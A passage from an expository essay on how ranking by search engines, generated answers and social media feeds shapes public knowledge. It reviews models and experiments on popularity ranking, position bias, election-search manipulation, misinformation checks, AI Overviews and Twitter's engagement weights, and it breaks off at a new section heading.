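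The number ν (nu), between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the ranking changes. Clicks raise a site's score, and a higher score brings more clicks.

### One misleading site against two

In a small example of these rules, nine websites start with equal scores, and most of them are right. Sixty per cent of readers have a correct hunch (p = 0.6), and every reader knows which answer most sites give (μ = 1). Readers give their hunch and the majority answer equal weight (γ = 0.5), and the ranking changes quickly (ν = 0.5).

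Readers with a correct hunch never click on a misleading site, because both considerations favour the accurate ones. For the other 40 per cent, the two considerations conflict. While all scores are equal, half of this group choose the misleading answer, so it gets 20 per cent of all clicks, whether one site gives it or two.

A single misleading site starts with a ninth of the total score, or 11.1 per cent, and attracts 20 per cent of clicks. Its new score is halfway between these, 15.6 per cent. A torn reader now chooses it with probability 0.60 instead of 0.50, which raises its expected share of clicks to 23.8 per cent, and its score rises again. Two misleading sites start with a combined 22.2 per cent of the score. Together they also attract 20 per cent of clicks, but this is less than their starting share, so their combined score falls.

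The table follows the average reader and gives the misleading sites' combined shares in per cent.

| Reader | One site: score | One site: clicks | Two sites: score | Two sites: clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.1 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| 2nd | 15.6 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| 3rd | 19.7 | 26.5 | 20.2 | 18.8 |
| 5th | 25.7 | 29.4 | 18.9 | 18.0 |
| 10th | 30.7 | 31.2 | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| Long run | 31.4 | 31.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

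A lone misleading site gets almost twice the audience of two such sites combined. It also ranks first, because the eight accurate sites have less than 9 per cent each. When there are two misleading sites, they rank last with 8 per cent each. Real readers would make the scores fluctuate, so Germano and Sobbrio prove their results for a ranking that changes very slowly and settles at the same long-run values.

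Germano and Sobbrio prove that an answer's total share of clicks falls as more sites report it, so long as those sites do not turn from a minority into a majority. They call this the "advantage of the fewer". It applies to accurate sites too, so a large mainstream majority gets less traffic in total than a small one. They suggest that this helps explain how misinformation spreads, since often only a few sites carry a dubious story.

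The effect disappears if readers ignore the ranking. It also disappears if they care only about their hunch or only about the majority, because a high rank then cannot lead them to choose the other answer. Germano and Sobbrio report that the effect persists under many other changes, including ranking by strict position instead of by score.

This effect depends on dividing a site's value by the number of sites with the same answer. Without that step, the number of sites does not affect the long-run result in the basic model. The division is reasonable if someone looks for doubts about vaccines and then picks a site that offers them. It is less reasonable if someone reads down the list and judges each result separately, since more misleading sites would then give that person more chances to click on one.

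The model also bears on the older dispute about entrenchment. In it, ranking by popularity widens a site's lead only if readers favour high-ranked sites strongly enough. Germano and Sobbrio vary the strength of this preference by raising the score to a power, α (alpha), in the formula for clicks. Suppose two sites report the same answer and one starts with a higher score. As more readers arrive, the lead grows if α is above 1 and fades if α is below 1. If α is exactly 1, the ratio between the sites stays the same.

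### When popularity ranking spreads knowledge

Germano and Sobbrio judge a ranking by the long-run chance that a reader clicks on a site with the right answer, assuming readers absorb what they read. Their baseline is a random ordering of sites.

In the nine-site case, 80 per cent of readers reach an accurate site under random ranking. Popularity ranking raises this to 84 per cent when there are two misleading sites, but lowers it to about 69 per cent when there is only one. If readers care less about confirming their hunches (γ = 0.2), even a lone misleading site eventually loses all its readers under popularity ranking, whereas 8 per cent would still reach it under random ranking.

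The same pattern holds in general. Popularity ranking does better than random order if readers have a weak enough taste for like-minded news and know well enough what most sites say. Their clicks then push accurate sites up and lead later readers to them, although no reader knows what earlier readers thought. If readers have a stronger taste for like-minded news, popularity ranking still does better as long as websites are not too accurate. This surprising condition follows from the advantage of the fewer. When websites in general become more accurate, fewer misleading ones remain, and those few can attract more readers than before.

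To represent personalisation, the model gives each of two groups its own ranking. The groups differ in their taste for like-minded news. A setting from 0 to 1 determines how far each group's ranking ignores the other group's clicks. Germano and Sobbrio prove that, when the groups are the same size, more personalisation widens the gap in how often they read sites that report the majority answer. They call this belief polarisation, although it measures reading rather than belief.

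Giving groups of readers separate rankings can reduce or increase the number misled. Suppose half the readers in the nine-site case have γ = 0.5 and the other half 0.2. With one misleading site and a shared ranking, about 27 per cent of the first group and 13 per cent of the second end up on it. With fully separate rankings, 31 per cent of the first group and none of the second do. This widens the gap between the groups but misleads fewer people overall, because the first group's clicks no longer affect the second group's ranking. With two misleading sites, a shared ranking eventually takes all readers to accurate sites, while separate rankings leave 16 per cent of the first group on misleading ones because that group no longer benefits from the second group's clicks.

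Germano and Sobbrio find more generally that personalisation tends to hinder the spread of knowledge where popularity ranking helps it, and to limit the damage where popularity ranking misleads. All of this applies to questions with one right answer for everybody. For a question such as where to have dinner, a personalised ranking may clearly be better.

The readers in the model are naive. They may click on a site because it is ranked first, but they infer nothing from its rank. Germano and Sobbrio also sketch a case where readers know how the system works and can watch the ranking change. These readers could work out what earlier readers had believed and, with enough readers, could identify the right answer almost with certainty. The improvement would be largest when most websites are wrong, because naive readers then follow the majority to the wrong answer.

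Oddly, this would require readers with some preference for like-minded news. If everybody followed the majority of websites, their clicks would not depend on their own hunches, so nobody could learn from those clicks. The naive reader is the more realistic assumption for search, because few people can watch a ranking change over time. But under that assumption, the model shows how rankings mislead people who do not think about them, and is of little use for understanding a public that has learned to distrust the top result.

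### Cats, dogs and the few

Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, tested the effect on people, using a simpler model in which items have fixed positions in a list. They recruited 786 participants online and asked each whether they were a cat person, a dog person or neither. Each participant then saw a list of 20 buttons, each for a photo of a cat or a dog, and clicked on one to see and rate the photo. There were eight groups of about 100 people, and the number of dog photos in a group's list was 17, 12, 8 or 3. The dog photos started at the bottom. In half the groups the order never changed, and in the others the most-clicked photos moved to the top.

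When the order was fixed, dog photos attracted 44 per cent of clicks if there were 17 of them and 27 per cent if there were three. When popularity set the order, they attracted 53 per cent if there were 17 and 71 per cent if there were three. The two groups who saw photos ordered by popularity had almost the same proportion of dog people, about 55 per cent, so a difference in taste does not explain why three dog photos attracted a larger share of clicks than 17.

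The groups in between followed the pattern less closely. Twelve dog photos attracted 69 per cent of clicks, and eight attracted 76 per cent, more than three did. Germano and colleagues point out that, by chance, the group with eight photos had more dog people (64 out of 99). When they simulated all the groups with the same mix of people, the dogs' share of clicks rose steadily from 47 to 75 per cent as the number of photos fell. A more serious weakness is that each arrangement ran only once. A few early clicks can determine how a popularity ranking develops, and one run cannot show how much of the outcome was luck. Choosing a pet photo also has no right answer, so the experiment tests where people click but not what they learn.

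If the effect applies to news, removing some misleading sites could backfire. Germano and colleagues warn that banning some "fake news" sources might increase the total traffic to those that remain. In the nine-site case, the two misleading sites together get 16 per cent of clicks, but if a regulator deleted one of them, the other would end up with 30 per cent. Banning both would avoid this. Germano and colleagues recommend a ranking that corrects for the number of sites on each side, which would also avoid it, though the search engine's operator would first have to decide what the sides are.

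### Extra credit for likes and shares

In these models every click counts the same. Social media platforms also count likes and shares, which some people give more often than others. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) extends the theory to include them. In the extended model, giving likes and shares more weight makes users more active but also increases misinformation and polarisation, and personalisation adds to the polarisation. The paper proposes a tax on such interactions to change what is profitable for the platform. It also reports survey evidence from Italy and the United States that Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which gave more weight to some forms of engagement, contributed to more extreme views and greater hostility between political camps.

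*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested the mechanism with 1,534 Americans. Each participant saw ten articles about the same event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right. They clicked on one and said whether they would like or share it. In one version everybody saw the same list, and each click earned an article one point. In the other, a like or share earned 100 extra points, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants had separate lists.

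In the second version, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20 per cent more on extreme articles from their own side, and clicks on centrist articles fell by 15 to 20 per cent, apparently because people with strong views react more. In an earlier part of the study, about half of those at either extreme said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of the others. Extra credit for reactions therefore gives the choices of people at the extremes more influence over what more moderate people on the same side see.

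The experiment changed the reward and personalisation at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. In simulations, personalisation had the stronger effect on polarisation. Each version also ran only three times per topic, which is too few for a statistical test that treats each run as one observation. The results still matched the simulations closely, and each version ran more than once, unlike with the dog photos.

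Popularity also attracts clicks when platforms display it as a number. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, attached random counts of likes and shares to articles and separately shuffled their order. Articles with the lowest number of likes received 7 per cent of clicks, and those with the highest received 21 per cent. The random counts carried no information about the articles, but a ranking that learns from clicks would still have moved the articles with more likes up.

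These studies attribute the bias to rewarding engagement at all. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which analyzes X's recommendation system, attributes it more narrowly to the step that adds different reactions into one score. That step counts quick and slower reactions as interchangeable evidence of quality, although misinformation attracts a different mix of the two than credible posts do. On this account, credible posts can get more total engagement than misinformation and still rank lower. X could then reduce the bias by changing how it adds up reactions, while still ranking by engagement.

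## The results page, and what people click and believe

Germano and Sobbrio's model assumes that readers favour high-ranked sites, and its main results disappear if readers ignore the ranking. Similarly, when a search engine puts a page first, this affects what the public knows only if people look at the first result more than the others, click on it more, and believe some of what they then read. The evidence that people look at it more is very good, the evidence that they click on it more is good, and the evidence about belief is harder to interpret.

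### From position to clicks

Coghlan and colleagues summarise studies of eye movements and clicks, which have repeatedly found that the top search result gets the most attention and that attention falls quickly below it. Few people go past the last result they can see without scrolling, usually the sixth or seventh on a desktop computer, and fewer still open a second page. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, cite a 2014 analysis in which the first result got 31 per cent of all clicks and the first five got more than two thirds.

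These figures alone do not demonstrate position bias, the tendency to look at and click higher results regardless of their content. Search engines try to put the best result first, and if they succeed, people who judge every result on its merits will also click mostly at the top. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the order without telling participants.

For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues used an eye tracker to record where American college students looked on the screen and for how long. The students, divided into three groups, each solved ten search tasks with results from Google. One group saw the results in Google's order, the second saw the first two results swapped, and the third saw all ten in reverse order.

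The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the snippets (the short extracts under the links) were less relevant to the task. Those with worse lists examined them more carefully but still succeeded less often. Pan and colleagues concluded that the students trusted Google's ordering more than their own judgement. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, also found that people searched for longer and succeeded less often when the right result was low on the first page.

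Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students at a German university. The results for looking were much the same, but the results for clicking differed. Students spent an average of 37.6 seconds on a reversed list and 16.5 on a normal one, and they looked at the top two places about equally often in all three groups, even when those places held Google's two lowest-ranked results. Google's top-ranked result got about 80 per cent of first clicks when it was at the top, 55 per cent in second place and 50 per cent at the bottom. In both lower places, it still got more first clicks than any result above it. Overall, position had more influence than relevance on where students looked, but less on what they clicked.

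The difference may have arisen because most of the German students were studying library science or related subjects, or because people had become better at searching in the intervening decade. The measure of relevance may also have contributed. Pan and colleagues had outside judges rate the results, whereas the German students rated them after finishing each task, when they knew which page had given them the answer. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this an advantage, but it could exaggerate the influence of relevance, since people may rate a page as relevant partly because they clicked on it. With only about eight students in each group, the study is too small to settle the matter.

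Both experiments used tasks with a correct answer, such as finding the year in which a hospital opened. A searcher can often tell from the snippet whether a page has the answer. Someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe can't check so quickly, and may rely more on the ranking.

*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper on biased online content, suggests that people learn this reliance from easy questions. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result is nearly always correct. People then carry the habit over to questions with no single right answer. If so, their trust in the ranking is reasonable for most searches but much less so for politically important ones.

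### Rankings and votes

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on search and belief, five randomised trials with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India.

The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each, and used the 2010 Australian election because participants knew little about it. According to Communications of the ACM, participants read short biographies of the two candidates for prime minister and stated a preference. They then used a search engine that linked to real web pages about the election. One group saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, a second saw pages favouring the opponent, and a third saw a balanced ranking. When participants said again how they would vote, they had moved towards the candidate their ranking favoured. The fourth experiment repeated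 this with more than 2,000 people from all 50 American states. The fifth recruited Indian voters during India's 2014 general election.

Epstein and Robertson's main finding is that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". They calculated this figure by dividing the increase in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate by the number who would have done so before searching. If 50 people in 100 prefer a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, the shift is 20%, although the candidate's support has risen by only 10 percentage points.

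Journalists have often mistaken the percentage increase in a candidate's supporters for the share of all voters who switched. Pacific Standard's *How Search Engine Rankings Affect Which Politicians People Vote For* reported that biased results caused at least 36 per cent of undecided voters to switch in the hypothetical election. If the voters began evenly split, a 36 per cent increase is a gain of 18 votes in a hundred. Zweig's *Watching the watchers*, a re-examination of the study, notes that Epstein has spoken of shifting "as many as 80%" of voters in some demographic groups. From an even split, that would be a gain of 40 votes in a hundred. Even the corrected numbers are large for an effect produced by a few minutes of reading.

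Most participants did not notice the bias. Epstein and Robertson could hide it completely by placing a page that favoured the other candidate near the top. In the fourth experiment, 8.6 per cent of participants recognised the bias, yet on average they shifted further than the others. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication, suggests that people may have too much faith in computers. Alternatively, those who read the most may have been more exposed to the bias and more likely to notice it.

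*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) repeated the basic experiment and measured opinions of each candidate on a ten-point scale. Among the 208 people who saw an ordinary list of biased results, the average impression of the favoured candidate barely changed, from 7.1 to 6.9, while that of the other candidate fell from 7.1 to 4.4. The ranking therefore seems to have worked mainly by showing people criticism of the other candidate.

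The size of this effect in a real election is uncertain. The San Diego participants had almost no information beyond the biographies and the search results, while real voters also have friends, television and party loyalties. The Indian experiment is the best test of this objection, since most of its participants already knew the candidates. According to Pacific Standard, the effect there was smaller but still statistically significant.

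The lists were also more one-sided than those a searcher would normally see, and participants stated their preferences immediately after reading, so the change may fade before polling day. But a voter may search several times during a campaign, and *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces larger and larger shifts. Repetition could therefore offset some of the fading if the results stayed biased throughout.

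Epstein and Robertson then calculated the winning margin below which a biased ranking could decide an election, and Epstein later attached the paper to *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The calculation uses the share of undecided voters with internet access and the share of those whom a ranking can influence. It also assumes that a shift in an experiment would carry over to actual votes, which is the least certain part of the argument. The experiments show that a search company could influence some undecided people by heavily biasing its results, but they provide no evidence that any company has done so.

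### Order or exposure

A ranking might influence belief in two ways. People might read results from both sides but give more weight to the higher ones, which psychologists call an order effect. Or they might adopt the view expressed by most of the pages they read, which is an exposure effect. Earlier experiments could not separate the two effects because the favoured side usually had both the higher positions and most of the results on the first page.

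In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate the effect of result order by showing each participant ten results, five for each side of a question. They recruited people with mild opinions on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease, and had 364 usable participants. In the most biased version, all five results for one side came above all five for the other. In the least biased, the two sides alternated more or less evenly, and a third version was in between. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the results and stated their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after.

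About 70 per cent of participants changed their opinion by at least one point, but the average change did not differ significantly between the three rankings. In a further statistical test, the data were about eight and a half times as likely if ranking had no effect as if it had one. Participants also did not perceive the heavily biased lists as less diverse. Draws and colleagues concluded that order effects probably do not drive the results of experiments like Epstein and Robertson's.

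This is weaker evidence against the influence of rankings than it seems, because the main test measured how far people's views moved but not in which direction. If a balanced list moves half its readers one point up and half one point down, and a biased list moves everyone one point up, the average distance is one point in both cases, even though only the biased list changed the average view.

In a follow-up analysis, Draws and colleagues found that direction did matter. In the most biased version, people moved 0.50 points towards support on average when the supporting pages came first, and 0.17 points away from it when the opposing pages came first. This is probably because they read different pages. Supporting pages made up 74 per cent of clicked results in the first case and 32 per cent in the second. Across all versions, people who clicked on a higher proportion of supporting pages also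 moved further towards support. The 77 participants who read the same number of pages from each side showed no sign of favouring the higher-ranked side.

The follow-up analyses were exploratory (the researchers chose them after seeing the data), so their results need confirmation. They suggest that people judge the pages they read fairly evenly but mostly read the ones near the top. If so, a search engine would influence belief by controlling which pages people read, and position bias would be enough to do this. That is still gatekeeping, and it resembles what Mr. Gates did when he chose which stories his readers saw and left them to make up their own minds.

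It also suggests that if the bias comes from exposure rather than order itself, mixing the two sides among the first few results would remove much of it. A search engine could never be fair to both sides if order itself mattered, because one of them has to come first. Draws and colleagues caution that their manipulation may have been too weak to produce the effect, because each list was balanced overall, whereas in earlier experiments one side had the majority.

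### Searching to check the news

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found in five experiments that searching online to check misinformation can make people more likely to believe it. Media literacy guides often advise people to search online when they doubt a news story.

In the first study, 3,006 Americans judged popular articles that were less than 48 hours old. The researchers encouraged half of them to search online before answering. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the correct one. Searching raised the proportion who rated a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from roughly 30 per cent to 36 per cent.

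In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. After searching, 17.6 per cent of those who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to true, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it changed theirs to false. The effect was almost the same in a test of the same articles three to six months later, which checked whether searching worked better once fact-checkers had had time to respond. It also appeared in a fourth experiment, with stories about Covid-19, a subject that reliable news outlets were covering heavily.

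In the fifth experiment, participants installed software that recorded their Google results. Searching increased belief in false stories by 10.7 points, and exposure to unreliable sites may explain the increase. Thirty-eight per cent of people who looked up a false story saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15 per cent of those who looked up a true one. The increase in belief was concentrated among people who saw unreliable sites. Those who saw only very reliable sites were as likely to believe the false story as people who had not searched.

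The wording of a query strongly affected whether it returned unreliable sites. About 9 per cent of queries were the article's headline or web address, and 77 per cent of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of the rest. One article claimed that Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates could lead to an "engineered famine" in the United States. No searches for "famine" without the word "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63 per cent of those with both words did. Reliable outlets rarely use the phrase, while the sites spreading the story do. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic or phrase like this, for which a search engine has little except poor sources to return.

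This comparison does not prove that poor results caused the belief. People who pasted in a headline had lower digital literacy on average and may have been easier to convince for other reasons. The experiments also compared searching with not searching, so they cannot isolate the effect of the ranking. In a data void, even perfect ranking would not help, because there are no better results to put first.

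Searching also increased belief in true stories, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. People in those two experiments seem to have become more likely to believe news in general, which is mostly helpful if most of the news they see is true. The results were worse in the three experiments where people judged a story, searched, and then judged it again. Belief in false stories rose by about seven points, and belief in true ones by only two to five.

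### What Google shows and what people choose

The strongest evidence against blaming the ranking comes from a study of ordinary searching. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature*, 2023) compared the news that Google showed people with the news they chose to read. Its lead researcher, Ronald Robertson, had worked with Epstein on the voting experiments.

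Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved every page of Google results they saw during the American election seasons of 2018 and 2020. The study recorded results pages for 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. It distinguished exposure (the links on the results page), follows (the results people visited directly afterwards) and overall engagement (all the sites they visited, by any route). Each news site had a partisanship score based on who shared it on Twitter, from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans).

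The table gives the gap in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown by Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The smallest gap, in what Google showed people in 2020, is about as large as the difference between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. The gap for all visits that year is about as large as the difference between Fox News and the further-right Breitbart. Differences in what people searched for, and in characteristics such as age, largely explained the gap in what Google showed them. Only 0.72 per cent of results pages in 2020 contained an unreliable news site, and a small number of people accounted for most visits to such sites.

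Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices, more than Google's algorithm, drive engagement with partisan and unreliable news. This is strong evidence against the claim that Google feeds each side its own news, because it comes from what real people saw on their own computers.

Comparing what Democrats and Republicans see provides much weaker evidence about gatekeeping itself. Mr. Gates rejected most of the copy, but his readers all got the same newspaper, so this comparison would have found no gap in exposure between the Democrats and Republicans among them. It would also find no gap if a search engine showed everyone the same narrow selection. To detect that kind of control, researchers would have to compare the results with the pages Google could have shown instead.

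People chose among the links Google showed them, so a follow reflects both the user's taste and Google's selection. The study does not measure how much a link's position influenced the choice. It also scored whole sites instead of individual articles, covered only desktop computers, and recorded only the first page of results.

The last row of the table counts against some of the larger claims about Google's power, because people reached much of their partisan news by other routes, such as typing a site's address. Ranking Breitbart low cannot keep away a reader who goes there directly. Google has the most control over people who have a question but no preferred source.

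The study also fits with the finding about "engineered famine". Google may return nearly the same results to two people who type the same query, but people with different beliefs often type different queries. Users therefore help select their own results, though they may not know it. Someone who copies a phrase from a false story probably does not mean to ask for more stories like it.

### From links to written answers

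All of these experiments assume that a searcher picks a link and reads the page. Google has gradually made this less necessary. For more than a decade it has shown extracted snippets, which are passages copied from a web page and placed above the links as a direct answer. In 2024 it introduced AI Overviews, which are generated answers at the top of many results pages.

Each change moved a decision from the searcher to the search engine. A searcher given a list of links chooses which page to read and what to take from it. When the engine extracts a snippet, it chooses the page and the passage, but the words are still the source's. When it generates an answer, it chooses several sources and writes the text itself, so Schroeder's claim that search engines supply no content no longer fits.

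Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation. The system turns the query into one or more searches and retrieves pages from an index, as in ordinary search. It selects the passages that seem most useful and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model then writes an answer from the passages and what it learned in training. The system adds links to some of the sources. It still cannot use a page outside the index as a source, and it is unlikely to use one that ranks fortieth.

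Errors can enter at every step. If someone asks about the "engineered famine", the system may retrieve only sites that use the phrase, and even an accurate summary of those sites will be wrong. It may select a passage without the sentence that qualified it, such as a dose of medicine without the warning that it is for adults. When it writes the answer, the model may add a detail that no source contains, or combine two sources that disagree into one confident statement. It may also cite a page that does not support the sentence next to it, which a reader can discover only by opening the page.

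Merging sources is the most serious of these problems for public knowledge. A searcher who sees ten links can notice that some disagree, but a single paragraph shows the disagreement only if the system retrieves both sides and the model includes them.

How often generated answers are wrong depends on the subject and the system. In 2025, Hu and colleagues published an audit of searches about baby care and pregnancy. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), AI Overviews appeared in 84 per cent of the audited results, gave inconsistent information, and often lacked medical safeguards or warnings. Inconsistent answers cannot all be right, but counting them does not give an error rate. An audit of the text also cannot show how many parents acted on it.

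A direct answer can replace some of a person's reading without making the results less persuasive. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested this by placing a biased answer box above biased search results for 213 people. They clicked on an average of 3.35 results, compared with 4.25 for the 208 people without a box. The shift towards the candidate the results favoured was 48.7 per cent with the box and 44.1 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

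### Clicks after an answer

Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center measured what people do when an AI Overview appears in their ordinary Google searches. They recorded the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025, including 68,879 different searches. About 18 per cent of the searches produced an AI Overview. Questions and longer queries were more likely to produce one.

People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing after 26 per cent of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

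The comparison is observational, so AI Overviews may not have caused the whole difference. Google shows them more often for questions, and someone who asks a simple question may need only a one-sentence answer, with or without an overview. The difference remained after Chapekis and colleagues accounted for the form of the query and each person's habits, but queries of the same length can still require different amounts of reading. Someone who stops browsing may have found the answer or given up.

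The researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, but people had made the searches in March, so some pages may have shown an overview at one time and not the other. Such mismatches would tend to make the two groups look more alike, so the real difference could be larger. The researchers also checked for clicks on only the first three cited sources, so the 1 per cent figure may be slightly too low.

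Being selected as a source for an answer no longer brings a website visitors the way a high rank did. A site about local birds might supply the key sentence in an answer that thousands of people read, yet receive only a few dozen visits. Searchers can check the answer against its citations, but hardly any do. The answer may now be most of what they read, so if Draws and colleagues are right that people adopt the view that dominates their reading, searchers may adopt whatever view the answer presents.

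A randomised trial avoids the main weakness of the Pew comparison, because chance determines who sees an answer. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses one that *The Washington Post* ran on its own website in October and November 2024. Of 37,561 readers who used the site's search, 10,922 saw a generated answer, which cited up to five articles, above the usual results. The others saw only the results. Both groups searched the same collection of articles. The groups differed slightly before the trial, but adjusting for this barely changed the estimates.

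The study reports that generative search diversified collective attention and also increased the consumption of shared information. These findings are compatible because readers as a whole can spread their attention over more articles while any two who ask about the same event see more of the same facts. The broader attention runs against the fear that generated answers will concentrate everyone's attention on a few sources.

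Google's case may be different, because the *Post* searched only its own articles. The newspaper's editors had already approved everything an answer could cite, and every click on a source stayed on its site. A search engine that bases answers on the whole web has to select between publishers of very different quality, which the trial did not test.

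## Social media feeds, and selection without a search query

Someone who opens Facebook or X hasn't entered a query, so the company has to guess what they would like to see. It relies mainly on their past behaviour, such as what they have liked, clicked on or lingered over. Economists call such evidence *revealed preferences*, in contrast to *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want. A search query is a brief stated preference. A click may express interest, but people also click because they are bored or angry. Much of the dispute about feeds is over what happens when a platform treats all these clicks alike.

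### The scoring rule

Engagement ranking generally follows one formula:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The sum has a term for each action a user might take, such as liking or replying to a post, and the company sets each term's weight.

In March 2023, Twitter published part of its ranking code, giving outsiders a rare look at real weights. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that the first version counted a like half as much as a retweet and a reply 27 times as much as a retweet. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* mentions that Twitter soon changed the list. The revised weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

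Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking one post and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. For a second post, the chances are 4 per cent and 3 per cent. Leaving out all other actions, the scores are:

first post: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185

second post: 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.425

The second post ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it as the first. With the original weight of 27 for a reply, it would score 0.83 and the first post 0.32. In this example the second post ranks higher whenever a reply counts for more than three likes, so Twitter could have cut the weight of replies by almost 90% without changing the order.

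Some weights were negative. A report to the moderators counted for about −369, according to helloai's *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*. If the second post also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of provoking a report, its score would fall to 0.056 and it would rank below the first. A post that starts an argument therefore gains from it, unless the models predict that the user will complain.

These weights are now out of date. Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X, promised to keep the published code up to date, but Social Media Today reports that the company did not. In January 2026 X published the code of a new system, and Musk promised further releases every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Another release, on 15 May 2026, included a version of the ranking process that outsiders can run.

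X (2026) describes a system that ranks posts with a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. The transformer predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and X still computes the final score as a weighted combination of these probabilities. The main change is in how X makes the predictions. In 2023 the models used hundreds of features of posts and users that engineers had specified. X says it has removed all of these, so the transformer has to learn patterns directly from people's past behaviour.

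Publishing code has made X's feed easier to study than most, but Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubts that a partial release will bring clarity, partly because it leaves Grok's role in ranking unclear. The code is also less informative than it would have been in 2023, because the new design relies on patterns learned by a transformer, which are not written in its code, whereas a list of features shows what the engineers thought was relevant.

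### Ferguson and the ice buckets

On 9 August 2014, a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager. Local protests followed, and on the evening of 13 August police in armoured vehicles pointed guns at the protesters. Zeynep Tufekci, a scholar of social movements, followed about a thousand people on Twitter, which still showed posts in chronological order, and that night posts about Ferguson filled her feed. Her Facebook feed showed no sign of the protests and was full of the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people filmed themselves pouring cold water over their heads for a medical charity. In 2015 Tufekci used this contrast to argue that ranking algorithms had become gatekeepers of public debate.

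In *How News Flows on Social Media*, an excerpt from her 2017 book *Twitter and Tear Gas*, Tufekci attributes the contrast to the signals Facebook collected. The main one was the "Like" button, and few people want to "like" a teenager's death. Many also did not know what to comment while the facts were unclear. The Ice Bucket Challenge was easy to like, and it produced videos, comments and mentions of friends, all of which Facebook's algorithm favoured. A story with few reactions drops in the ranking, so fewer people see it and fewer can react. Tufekci calls this an "algorithmic spiral of silence". On her account, it could happen without anyone at Facebook opposing the protests or even thinking about them.

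Tufekci switched Facebook to chronological order and found that some of her friends had been posting about Ferguson, but Facebook had not been showing her those posts. This is direct evidence of selection, though only for one account over a few days. The comparison with Twitter is weaker, because she followed different people there. Neither comparison can establish that Facebook left the posts out because they lacked likes, since Tufekci could not see the scores.

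Many other users reported the same experience, and in 2016 Facebook released an internal document, already leaked to *The Guardian*, that compared popular topics in August 2014. It indicates that posts about Ferguson trailed far behind those about the Ice Bucket Challenge. The contrast was therefore not limited to Tufekci's account. But people may have posted more about the Ice Bucket Challenge, and the totals alone cannot show how much of the gap came from the algorithm.

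Tufekci also claims that Ferguson became national news only because the story could spread on Twitter without algorithmic filtering. About three million tweets preceded most of the national coverage, but reporters had already come to the town, and police arrested two of them, from *The Washington Post* and *The Huffington Post*, on 13 August. News outlets tend to cover the arrest of their own staff, so the story might well have spread anyway.

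Tufekci's more lasting point is that people have trouble noticing what a feed leaves out. When Turkish television ignored the Gezi Park protests in 2013, everyone could see the omission, and crowds marched to the stations to demand coverage. A Facebook user sees only one feed, so an activist whose post gets no response cannot tell whether the algorithm buried it or people saw it and did not care. Many users at the time did not know there was an algorithm. Tufekci cites a small American study in which 62.5 per cent were unaware of it, and when she asked a class of 20 students how Facebook chose what to put at the top of their feeds, two knew. The others assumed that friends who did not react to their posts were ignoring them.

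Facebook later began counting the time people spent looking at a story and added reactions such as "sad" and "angry". These changes address the weakness Tufekci identified, although the company still chose which reactions to offer and how much each counted.

### Individual choice as the public interest

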